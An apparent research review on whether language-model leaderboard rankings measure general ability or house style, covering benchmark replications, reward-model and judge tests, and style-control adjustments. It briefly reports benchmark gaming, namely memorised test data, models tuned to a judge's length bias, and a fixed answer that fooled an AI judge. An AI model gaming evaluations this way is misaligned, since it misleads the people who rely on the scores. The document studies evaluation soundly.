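The classic test of this kind predates chatbots. It used ImageNet, a collection of photographs, where a model's only task is to name the object in each one. Researchers had been tuning models on the same test photographs for almost ten years, and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the progress was real. The team collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and chose and labelled them by the original procedure.

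Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st on both sets, and AlexNet, which had started the boom in image recognition in 2012, was 64th on both. The leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, but their original scores were close, at 82.9% and 82.5%, with overlapping margins of error. Scores across all the models ranged from 21% to 83%, and such a wide spread made it easier for the order to stay the same.

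Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall so far without changing the order. Give each model a skill s and each photograph a difficulty, and let the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². If Φ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a point, a model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Two hypothetical models with skills of 1 and 0.5 get 76% and 64% of photographs right when μ = 0 and σ² = 1. On harder photographs with μ = 0.5 and the same σ², they get 64% and 50%. Both drop by more than 12 points, but the more skilled model stays ahead, as it would for any μ and σ. Recht and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. The illustration includes no model-by-question interaction, so a real ranking should be somewhat less stable.

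*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews two newer image collections, LAIONet and ImageNot, on which accuracy again dropped sharply while rankings stayed stable. For ImageNot, researchers retrained six well-known kinds of model from scratch and found that the gains between them were similar to those on ImageNet.

For language models, the closest equivalent is GSM1k. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, suspected that some models had seen the questions of GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, during training. To build GSM1k, they paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from language models, and matched them to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared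 with the 20% expected from guessing.

Some models did much worse on the new problems. The largest drop was 8 percentage points, and whole families, such as Phi and Mistral, tended to lose ground. The strongest models lost little or nothing. Zhang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation, but they list the scores of 63 models on both sets, from which one can calculate it:

| Models | Number | Range of scores on GSM8k | Spearman correlation between old and new problems |
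|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 1% to 93% | 0.99 |
| Those above 70% on GSM8k | 28 | 72% to 93% | 0.95 |
| Those between 75% and 83% on GSM8k | 14 | 75% to 83% | 0.71 |

The ranking of all 63 models is about as stable as a ranking can be, and preferences about prose style didn't affect it. The same seven models took the top seven places on both sets. But the correlation drops quickly as the range narrows. On 1,205 problems, a score of 78% has a margin of error of about ±2.3 points, and the 14 models in the last row span less than 8 points.

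Some of the changes in that group have causes other than chance. Math-Shepherd, a model trained specially for mathematics, fell from 12th of 63 to 20th. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training leaked the correct chains of reasoning for GSM8k. Memorising the old questions raises a model's score on those questions but not on new ones, so it makes a ranking less stable.

House style still has some effect on this benchmark. The marking program takes the last number in a reply as the answer, so a model that writes its answers in an unexpected form can lose marks for correct arithmetic. DeepSeek-Math, another specialist, scored 19% on GSM8k with the standard prompt and 76% with a prompt that used different examples and slightly different wording for the answer. Arithmetic ability can't explain such a large difference, and the answer format is the most likely cause. With the standard prompt,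 the model ranked 55th on the old problems and 53rd on the new ones, so its low rank was stable but a poor guide to its mathematical ability. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in rigid marking when they reworded questions.

*MMBench-Live* (2026) replaces the questions in a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, and the overall order of the models largely stayed the same. The old and new versions agreed less on single skills than on the overall average, as one would expect if averaging across skills accounts for much of the stability. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found that rankings mostly stay the same when questions are paraphrased.

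The evidence is weaker for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites correlations between rankings on public tasks and on hidden ones. The correlation was 0.69 for planning, across 20 entries, and −0.13 for carrying tasks out, across 13 entries, with a confidence interval from about −0.64 to 0.45. With so few entries, a moderate correlation is still possible, but these results give no reason to assume that an agent ranking would hold on new tasks.

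### A general factor

New arithmetic problems still test arithmetic, but the questions on a preference leaderboard range from mortgages to poems. The ability explanation therefore works only if models that are good at one kind of task are also good at most others.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for this in the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult puzzles. In one task, the model has to identify the shape that a piece of drawing code produces, and in another it has to spot sarcasm. All the questions were multiple choice, and a model's answer was the option it gave the highest probability. The models didn't have to write anything, so neither an appealing style nor an odd answer format could affect their scores.

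Model rankings were positively correlated for every pair of tasks. Spearman's rho averaged 0.64. It was lowest (0.11) between judging sentences about sport and working out who is lying, and highest (0.93) between two tasks that both involve looking up items in a list. A model that did well on one task usually did well on the others, even when the tasks had little in common.

Size explains part of this pattern, since the models ranged from less than 1 billion parameters to more than 140 billion. Kearns predicted each model's score on each task from its size, then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores across tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so a model that does better than others of its size on one task still tends to do better on other tasks.

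Kearns also used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why scores on different tasks rise and fall together. In the simplest version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns believes this factor is largely a stand-in for model size and prefers a version in which size influences several factors and scores follow an S-shaped curve. In that version, the three largest factors account for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no information about size gave almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than the addition of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor.

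The number of factors matters less here than it does to Kearns. If bigger models are better at nearly everything, they have more general ability in the ordinary sense, and a ranking of big and small models will stay the same on new questions even if style has no effect.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard as Kearns. It adopted one with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. This is closer to the formula for V_M, since it resembles ability plus interaction. It fitted the correlations between answers better than six unrelated factors did, but it was hardly any better at predicting held-out answers. Answers to some questions were also more strongly correlated than any of the structures could explain. Many of the 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, so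 the sample is much less varied than its size suggests.

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, extends the search to commercial models and a wider range of benchmarks. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation. The first component captured about half of the variation. Epoch AI calls it general capability because it gave positive and fairly similar weights to benchmarks as different as graduate-level science questions, software repair and competition mathematics. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models, which may make the data look a little more orderly than they are.

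The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This is a profile of the models' abilities rather than a house style of writing. A company can give its models a recognisable character without making their answers any more or less pleasant. On a preference leaderboard, that profile would show up as interaction, with Claude models gaining places when the questions involve agent work.

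Epoch AI considers two explanations for the general component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve them all at once because customers want them all. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since focusing on agents and coding did not make Anthropic's models exceptional at mathematics. Either world would produce a stable ranking on familiar kinds of question. But in the contingent world, the ranking could change on a kind of question that no developer had prepared for.

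Rankings on separate benchmarks also agree fairly well with each other. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. In Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated*, it warns that some of the highest values come from comparing models released years apart, which differ on almost any task. (*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares rankings across 56 benchmarks to see whether those with the same stated purpose agree.)

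A correlation of 0.68 is well short of 1. If a preference leaderboard ranked models in almost the same order for tax advice as for love poems, its rankings would be more stable than answer-key benchmark rankings usually are across such different subjects. That would be a reason to suspect that style was influencing the rankings, but only a weak one unless the comparison used the same models and similar numbers of questions.

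### Tests that can separate ability from style

Ability alone can make a ranking stable, but on a leaderboard where style can win votes, the stability may have another cause. Finding the cause requires changing something that affects ability (A_i) and style (S_i) differently.

Suppose an evaluator marks 500 questions, with V_M = 1 and V_I = 25 as before. A second evaluator, who recognises ability just as well but doesn't care about style, marks 500 new ones. If ability and style are unrelated, these are the expected correlations with the first ranking:

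| Share of V_M that comes from ability | Same evaluator, new questions | Second evaluator, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 0.95 | 0.00 |

New questions alone give 0.95 in every row. The second evaluator gives a different answer in each.

In real data, ability and style probably go together, because the companies that train the most capable models can also afford to refine those models' style. If ability and style reward vary equally and have a correlation of 0.6, the second evaluator's ranking would have a correlation of 0.81 with the first instead of 0.66. A ranking that depended heavily on style could then still look fairly sound.

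Nobody has an evaluator who is certain to ignore style, so researchers use four more practical tests. Each has its own weakness.

| Test | If general ability sets the order | If house style sets the order | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the question and show the evaluator only the answers | The order loosens, because the evaluator can't check whether an answer fits the request | The order stays almost the same | An answer often gives away its question, and a capable model's answer may look good without it |
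| Adjust the ratings for length and formatting | Most models keep their places | Models with a popular style fall and plainer writers rise | A longer answer may be longer because it contains more, and the adjustment misses features such as tone |
| Rewrite the answers, changing the manner but not the content | Verdicts follow the content | Verdicts follow the manner | The rewriting may add mistakes or remove useful detail |
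| Change the evaluator | The order holds for any evaluator who can recognise a good answer | The order changes if the new evaluator has different tastes | Two evaluators may share a taste, and a weak evaluator may miss real differences in ability |

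## Can a model's house style earn a high score whatever the question?

House style can keep a ranking stable only if models keep a recognisable style from question to question and evaluators reward that style. Models certainly do keep one. The evidence that evaluators reward it whatever the question is much weaker, and several experiments that pair answers with the wrong questions provide evidence against this.

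### Recognising a model by its writing

One way to look for house style is to train a text classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. If all models wrote alike, the classifier would do no better than chance. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on 1,000 more from each. It named the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

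To find out where the clues were, they altered the answers in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy among the five models |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with placeholders for the text | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases | 91.4% |
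| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Vocabulary alone is a strong clue to which model wrote a response. Shuffling the words removes grammar and argument but lowers the accuracy of identifying the model by only about 8 points. GPT-4o tended to use "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude tended to use "according to" and "based on".

The signature persists when the questions change, which matters more for leaderboards. Sun and colleagues tested this on four smaller open models, using four collections of prompts, two of which came from real users' conversations. They trained a classifier on the answers to one collection and tested it on the answers to the other three. In all twelve combinations, accuracy was between 88% and 99%, compared with 25% for guessing. Changing the instructions also made little difference. Accuracy fell from 96% to 93%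 when the prompts asked for one short paragraph, and to 91% when they asked for plain text without lists or bold type.

The classifier still identified the source model 91% of the time after a second language model had paraphrased the answers and removed much of their original wording. Some of the signature must therefore lie in the content of the answers. According to an LLM that compared them, ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations and Claude tended to keep to the main points. Adding background or a worked example changes both the style and the substance of an answer, so house style can't be neatly separated from ability.

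Developers can also transfer a signature from one model to another. Sun and colleagues took an untuned model, Qwen2.5-7B, and trained one copy on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. When the team instead trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A weak model could probably pick up much of a strong model's style this way without gaining its ability.

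Image captions show the same pattern. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) had four models describe 10,000 images and could identify which model wrote a caption 99.5% of the time. With three of the models, accuracy stayed above 95% for most paraphrases.

They then gave the three models' captions to an image generator and tried to work out from each picture which model had written the caption. The best accuracy was about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. The signature was obvious in the text but had little effect on the pictures.

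Evaluators don't necessarily reward a recognisable style. A classifier needs only one consistent difference to tell models apart, however trivial, and Sun and colleagues reached about 50% accuracy from the first word or word fragment of an answer. If one model always began with "Certainly!" and its rival never did, a classifier could separate them perfectly, but voters might not care. The style reward S_i in the formula for an evaluator's score would then be zero for both models.

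### Scoring without the question

If an evaluator rewards only style, it should give about the same scores when it can't see the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* with mathematics reward models, which estimate how likely a solution is to be correct. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem, scored them normally, then changed the problem statement and scored them again.

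Deleting the problem changed the scores least, and substituting a different problem changed them more. Keeping the problem but replacing its numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on GSM8k's school arithmetic problems.

Developers often use such reward models to pick the best of several solutions by the same model, so Xu and colleagues also measured how well that worked with each kind of input. These are the average percentages of correct answers on four mathematics benchmarks:

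| Model that wrote the solutions | Reward model | Single solution | Best pick, right problem | Best pick, no problem | Best pick, wrong problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | Llama, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | Llama, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |

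(The reward models picked from 8 solutions for Llama and from 16 for Qwen.)

In the first row, picking the best solution raised accuracy by 10.4 points when the problem was shown and by 7.4 points when it was hidden, so about 70% of the benefit didn't depend on the problem statement. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is internally consistent, and that people overestimate how much the models understand the problem.

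The first part of that conclusion seems right, but it isn't evidence for house style. A solution to a word problem usually repeats the important facts, for example "Tom had 12 apples and ate 5, so he has 7 left". A reward model can check that 12 − 5 = 7 without having seen the problem. Solutions with sound steps are more often correct, so an evaluator that prefers them is rewarding quality, even if it doesn't need the question to do so.

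The other two changes show that the reward models use the problem when they have it. If they ignored it, changing its numbers would have made no difference. With the wrong problem, nearly all the benefit disappeared in three of the four rows, and both Llama reward models did slightly worse than no selection. A wrong problem hurts more than a missing one because it contradicts every solution, good or bad.

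### Scoring under the wrong question

Most questions on a preference leaderboard aren't mathematical, and many answers don't restate what the user wanted. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) ran wrong-question tests on general reward models, attaching answers to other prompts. They report the results in the later sections and appendix of *Poolwise*, which is mainly about how to choose good training data.

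They used six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and the 519 validation prompts of HelpSteer2, a collection of answers that people have rated for helpfulness. Each reward model scored every answer paired with its original prompt, with four random prompts from the collection, and with three related tasks that a language model wrote. The related tasks stayed close to the original prompt but asked for something else. The drops in the table are in standard deviations of the original scores.

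| Reward model | Drop under unrelated prompts | Drop under related tasks | Answers that scored highest under their own prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 3.65 | 1.90 | 99% |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 3.60 | 2.55 | 98% |
| DPA | 3.37 | 1.77 | 94% |
| URM | 3.25 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 3.16 | 2.16 | 99% |
| Tulu 3 | 1.09 | 1.08 | 88% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 3.16 standard deviations puts an average answer below 99.9% of the original scores. Tulu 3's drop of 1.09 puts it below about 86% of them. The last column compares each answer's score under its own prompt with its scores under four unrelated prompts, so the result expected by chance is 20%.

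Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, with differences among three paraphrases of each prompt accounting for 1% to 5% of the variation in scores. But replacing the prompt with a narrower or broader version, which changed only part of the request, lowered the reward models' scores by 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations.

To test whether the substituted prompts attract low scores whatever the answer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every answer with the same stock reply. The original prompt then scored higher than all four unrelated ones about 20% of the time, as chance predicts. Against related tasks, though, two of the six reward models still favoured the original prompt, so part of their drop on related tasks does not depend on the answer.

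The training method also affects how sensitive a reward model is to an answer's relevance. Training on votes uses pairs of answers to the same question, so the reward model rarely has to tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models from the same starting point, some on pairs and some on ratings of single answers. In the models with 1.7 billion parameters, unrelated prompts lowered scores by about 2.0 standard deviations after training on pairs and by about 2.8 after training on ratings. Training on pairs made the models less sensitive to relevance than training on ratings did, but a drop of 2.0 is still large.

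LLM judges react similarly. On HelpSteer, an older dataset, three open LLM judges scored responses 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations lower when they were paired with unrelated prompts. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) tested an LLM-based system that scores answers to questions about competencies such as collaboration. The same answers averaged 3.11 when paired with their own question, 2.38 with another question on the same competency, and 1.69 with a question on a different competency.

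None of these evaluators ignores content completely. A tidy guide to pruning roses would still lose a lot of points if the question were about getting wine out of a carpet.

But that doesn't show how evaluators choose between relevant answers. Nearly every answer on a leaderboard addresses its question, so the models earn about the same credit for relevance, and it has little effect on their order. An evaluator could reject every guide to roses offered in reply to a question about carpets and still rank the relevant answers by their headings.

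Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report a measurement closer to this problem. HelpSteer has four human-rated answers to each prompt. They compared answers to the same prompt and calculated how many standard deviations a reward model's score rose when the human rating was one standard deviation higher. Then they repeated the calculation after replacing the prompt with either a fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", or unrelated prompts.

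| Reward model | Own prompt | Fixed instruction | Unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| DPA | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| URM | 0.41 | −0.19 | −0.17 |
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 0.39 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 0.34 | −0.13 | −0.22 |
| Tulu 3 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

Under unrelated prompts, the scores from ArmoRM, DPA and Tulu 3 kept less than half of their agreement with human raters. For the other three reward models, the agreement reversed, so the answers that people preferred tended to get lower scores. If writing style alone explained the agreement, changing the prompt would not have reduced it. A more helpful answer is probably more specific to its question, which makes it seem more out of place under a different one.

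The results on HelpSteer2 are less dramatic. Under unrelated prompts, agreement with human raters stayed slightly positive for all six reward models, between 0.06 and 0.23. Tulu 3 kept the most, 0.23 of its original 0.30, so most of its agreement came from something visible in the answer alone, which could be good style, sound reasoning or both.

This measurement can't detect every kind of style reward. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers with bullet points and the human raters don't care about them, that bias won't affect the agreement with or without the right prompt. The measurement also compares single answers to the same prompt, whereas a leaderboard averages over hundreds of prompts, where a slight bias toward one model's style could add up.

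### A judge that did better without the question

Hiding the question can even improve an LLM judge's verdicts. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash look for errors in answers from HaluEval QA, which pairs correct answers to factual questions with made-up ones. They had predicted that the judge would do worse without the question. Instead, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of wrong answers that the judge flags and the share of correct answers that it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5.)

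The judge wrongly flagged 54% of the correct answers when it was shown the question and 20% when it wasn't. Its accuracy on correct answers therefore rose by 34 points. Its average accuracy across correct and made-up answers rose by 14.5 points, so the share of made-up answers it caught must have fallen by about 5 points. The whole improvement came from flagging fewer correct answers.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and grade against it, so it would mark a correct answer wrong if the two differed. They can't be sure, because the two prompts also differed in wording.

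Whatever the mechanism, this result isn't an example of a judge ignoring content. If the question caused the change, the judge was relying on it heavily, and that made its verdicts worse.

The result also doesn't mean that leaderboards should hide the question. Short factual answers are unusual because a judge may be able to recognise a false one without any context. (The made-up answers might also have had a recognisable style, which the judge was partly detecting.) Hiding the question is harmful when it states what the answer must do. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had a judge criticise answers without seeing the instructions for them, and the models then revised their answers. The share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told to revise without any criticism, it rose to 87%.

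Giving the judge the right evidence helped it more than hiding the question did. When the judge also had the background facts for each HaluEval question, it flagged only 15% of the correct answers.

### Fooling a judge

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from giving the same irrelevant answer to every question.

That was a serious weakness in the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, but we can infer little from it about the judge's ordinary rankings. The researchers designed their answer to deceive the judge, and models on a leaderboard don't normally write anything like it. A judge fooled by such an answer may still reject ordinary bad ones.

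The same experiment provides some evidence against content-blind scoring. Zheng and colleagues also tried fixed answers that merely sounded persuasive, some of which included praise for their own clarity, structure and accuracy. These answers were close to pure house style, since they were confident and identical for every question, but the judge gave them win rates below 1%.

### Ranking models under mismatched questions

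All these experiments measure how scores change or how an evaluator orders individual answers. But a leaderboard ranks models, and every model's score can fall a long way without changing the ranking, as with the new ImageNet photographs.

A more direct test would be to rank the models themselves under mismatched questions. It could use answers that a benchmark has already collected:

1. Rank the models in the usual way, with each answer under its own question.
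2. Shuffle the questions, so that the answers about carpets now appear under a question about mortgages. Use the same shuffle for every model, so that the models still compete under the same question.
3. Have the same evaluator score all the answers again.
4. Compare the two rankings, and compare both with an ordinary ranking on a separate set of questions, which shows how much agreement to expect when nothing is wrong.

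Suppose a mismatched question hides ability completely but leaves the style reward unchanged. For the earlier example (500 questions, with ability and style unrelated), the formula from the previous section gives an expected correlation between the two rankings of about 0.95 if style accounts for all of V_M, but only 0.25 if it accounts for a tenth.

Real results would be harder to interpret, because either assumption could be wrong. The mathematics experiments show that some ability remains visible without the right question. A capable model's explanation of mortgages is likely to be clear and free of contradictions, and an evaluator can see that even when the explanation is paired with an unrelated question. A ranking that stayed the same after the questions were shuffled could therefore reflect good reasoning as well as good presentation.

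If the ranking collapsed, that result would be ambiguous too. An LLM judge that scores answers from 1 to 5 might give a 1 to every answer paired with the wrong question. Any preference the judge had for headings would then not affect the scores, even if it decided most comparisons between relevant answers.

Two changes would reduce this second problem. Researchers could make the judge choose between two answers, so that it couldn't reject both. They could also produce a third ranking without showing the judge the question, so that it would have no reason to reject an answer as irrelevant. If the order held in both conditions, something visible in the answers would be responsible, and researchers could then rewrite the answers to find out whether it was style or content.

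It isn't clear that anyone has run this test on a leaderboard's models. Xu and colleagues compared rankings with and without the right problem and found that removing the problem changed the order least, but they were ranking different solutions by the same model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked five small models with their reward models, but kept every answer paired with its own question.

Sensitivity to the question doesn't seem to be enough to make an evaluator good at ranking models. Each of the five models answered only one of four mixes of questions, and the researchers compared the reward models' rankings with that of a large LLM judge that had scored the models on all the questions. The average Kendall correlation with the judge was 0.40 for ArmoRM, which reacted most strongly to unrelated questions, and 0.92 for Tulu 3, which reacted least. This is weak evidence because there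 were only five models, and Tulu 3 and the judge may simply give high scores to the same kinds of answers.

Running the direct test with an LLM judge would be cheap. Arena-Hard-Auto's judgments cost about $20 per model, so rescoring 20 models' existing answers under mismatched questions would cost roughly $400. Testing human voters would take more work. Visitors to Arena write the questions themselves, so the questions can't be hidden from them, and researchers would have to show recorded answers to new raters. All the wrong-question experiments described here used reward models or LLM judges, and human votes may depend on the question more or less than those models' scores do.

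## How far does the ranking change when length and formatting are adjusted for?

Style control uses the votes on a live leaderboard to estimate how much length and formatting each add to an answer's chance of winning, then removes that advantage from the ratings. Where researchers have tried this, most models stay fairly close to their old ranks, but a few move by dozens of places.

### How style control works

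LMSYS's August 2024 blog post *Does style matter?* explains the version of this adjustment that Chatbot Arena introduced. That version adjusts for four features of an answer: its length in tokens (the words and word fragments that language models produce) and its numbers of headings, bold passages and list items.

For every vote, a program counts these features in both answers and turns each pair of counts into a relative difference:

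(count in A − count in B) / (count in A + count in B)

The formula gives −0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and −0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. The program then divides each difference by its standard deviation across all the votes, which puts the four features on the same scale.

The next step adds these differences to the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinarily, the gap between two models' scores, a − b, is the log-odds that A wins, meaning the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by B's. With style control, the formula becomes

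log-odds that A wins = (a − b) + g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + g₃z₃ + g₄z₄

where z₁ to z₄ are the four differences and g₁ to g₄ are style coefficients, which estimate how much voters reward each feature. All models share the same coefficients. The program searches for the scores and coefficients that together make the actual votes most likely. The scores from this fit, rescaled in the usual way, are the adjusted ratings. They predict how often A would beat B if all four differences were zero.

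Suppose the coefficient for length is 0.2 and the relative differences in length have a standard deviation of 0.3. Model P typically answers in 725 tokens and model Q in 275. The relative difference is 450/1,000, or 0.45, which is 1.5 standard deviations. Length therefore adds 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 to P's log-odds, so P would win 57% of contests against Q if the two were otherwise equal.

On the leaderboard's scale, one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points, so 0.3 equals about 52 points. If P led Q by 80 points before the adjustment, it would lead by 28 afterwards, and its expected win rate would drop from 61% to 54%. If it had led by 40 points, the two models would swap places. In November 2026, 34 points separated first place from fifteenth in Arena's table, so an adjustment of 52 points could move a model near the top past many others.

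### From AlpacaEval to Chatbot Arena

The method began with an LLM judge. Dubois and colleagues showed how much win rates on AlpacaEval depended on answer length by asking the same models to write more or less. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9% when it was told to be as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and rose to 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

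To remove this effect, they fitted a regression with terms for the model, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. Then they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rates. They estimated a separate length coefficient for each model, whereas Chatbot Arena uses the same coefficients for all models. They also passed the length difference through a function that levels off, so that once the gap is large, widening it further has little effect.

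After the adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three styles. The adjustment raised the win rate of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Several open models with long answers lost eight places. Dubois and colleagues note that this fits the suspicion that some open models had exploited the judge's bias toward long answers.

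The adjustment also raised the Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an increase was not quite conclusive (p = 0.07). One possible reason agreement improved, even though Chatbot Arena's human voters also prefer longer answers, is that the AlpacaEval judge's preference was stronger than theirs. Another is that developers had tuned their models to the judge in ways that didn't impress people. Chatbot Arena also ranks models by preference, so closer agreement with it can't show that the adjusted ranking is a better measure of ability.

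LMSYS then applied the idea to human votes, partly to find out why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. These are the style coefficients for Chatbot Arena, in log-odds per standard deviation:

| What the regression included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
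| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. One standard deviation of extra length added about 43 points, and one standard deviation of extra list items added about 5. In the second row, which leaves out length, the figure for list items is about 19 points because long answers tend to contain more lists, so the figure includes some of the effect of length.

Two small models fell after the full adjustment, GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and a version of ChatGPT stayed in first place. On harder questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to tie with that version of ChatGPT, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th.

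*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. In August 2025, however, Arena returned its leaderboard for models with web search to Bradley–Terry ratings without style control, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat.

### Compar:IA's French votes

The most detailed recent estimates come from Compar:IA, a public arena that the French government launched in October 2024. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models, excluding ties. They counted only the text on the screen when the user voted, because some users kept chatting afterwards.

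They first adjusted for five kinds of formatting, then added length and seven measures of language, such as readability and sentence length. The most important of the seven was vocabulary variety, the proportion of different words within a moving window of 50 words. The proportion over a whole answer would fall as the answer got longer, but the window largely avoids this.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rise with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature. All the estimates come from regressions that also include the models' ratings.

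| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With all 13 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 27.0% | 19.0% | 11.0% |
| Headings | 22.3% | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| Lists | 16.8% | 6.6% | 1.7% |
| Emoji | 8.8% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| Code blocks | 4.8% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Length | – | – | 8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | 16.8% |

(The last column uses 127,092 votes, because some answers lacked a language measurement.)

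The estimate for bold shrinks by more than half from the first column to the last, and the estimate for lists almost disappears. Long answers often have headings, lists and bold text together, which makes their effects hard to separate, so each estimate depends on what else the regression includes. The adjusted ratings are less sensitive to this than the separate coefficients, because they depend on the combined effect. Even so, 11% higher odds corresponds to about 18 rating points, and the 16.8% for vocabulary variety, which isn't one of Arena's four features, corresponds to about 27.

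When only formatting is adjusted for, the adjusted and raw ratings have a correlation of 0.985 and predict different winners in only 5.3% of the contests. But Mistral Large falls from 3rd to 24th and Mistral Small from 9th to 33rd, while GPT-5.3 rises from 45th to 27th. When all 13 features are adjusted for, the correlation drops to 0.931, and 36 of the 116 models move by ten places or more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b falls 48 places and GPT-5.3 rises 43.

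In the crowded middle of a table of 116 models, a modest change in rating carries a model past dozens of others.

Compar:IA's public leaderboard, which has its own style control, changes even more. On 27 July 2026, switching the control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. The public leaderboard used a different set of votes, so these places don't match those in the research data. As Zilinskas and colleagues point out, a reader's expectation that GPT-5.3 will lead isn't independent evidence for the adjusted table, though it may make the table more believable to that reader.

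The house-style explanation requires people to reward formatting whatever the subject. Zilinskas and colleagues used the votes to estimate the effect of bold text separately for 14 subjects. The estimated effect was positive in all of them, although in three the margin of error included zero. A model that habitually uses bold text would therefore tend to gain from it on questions about both cooking and law.

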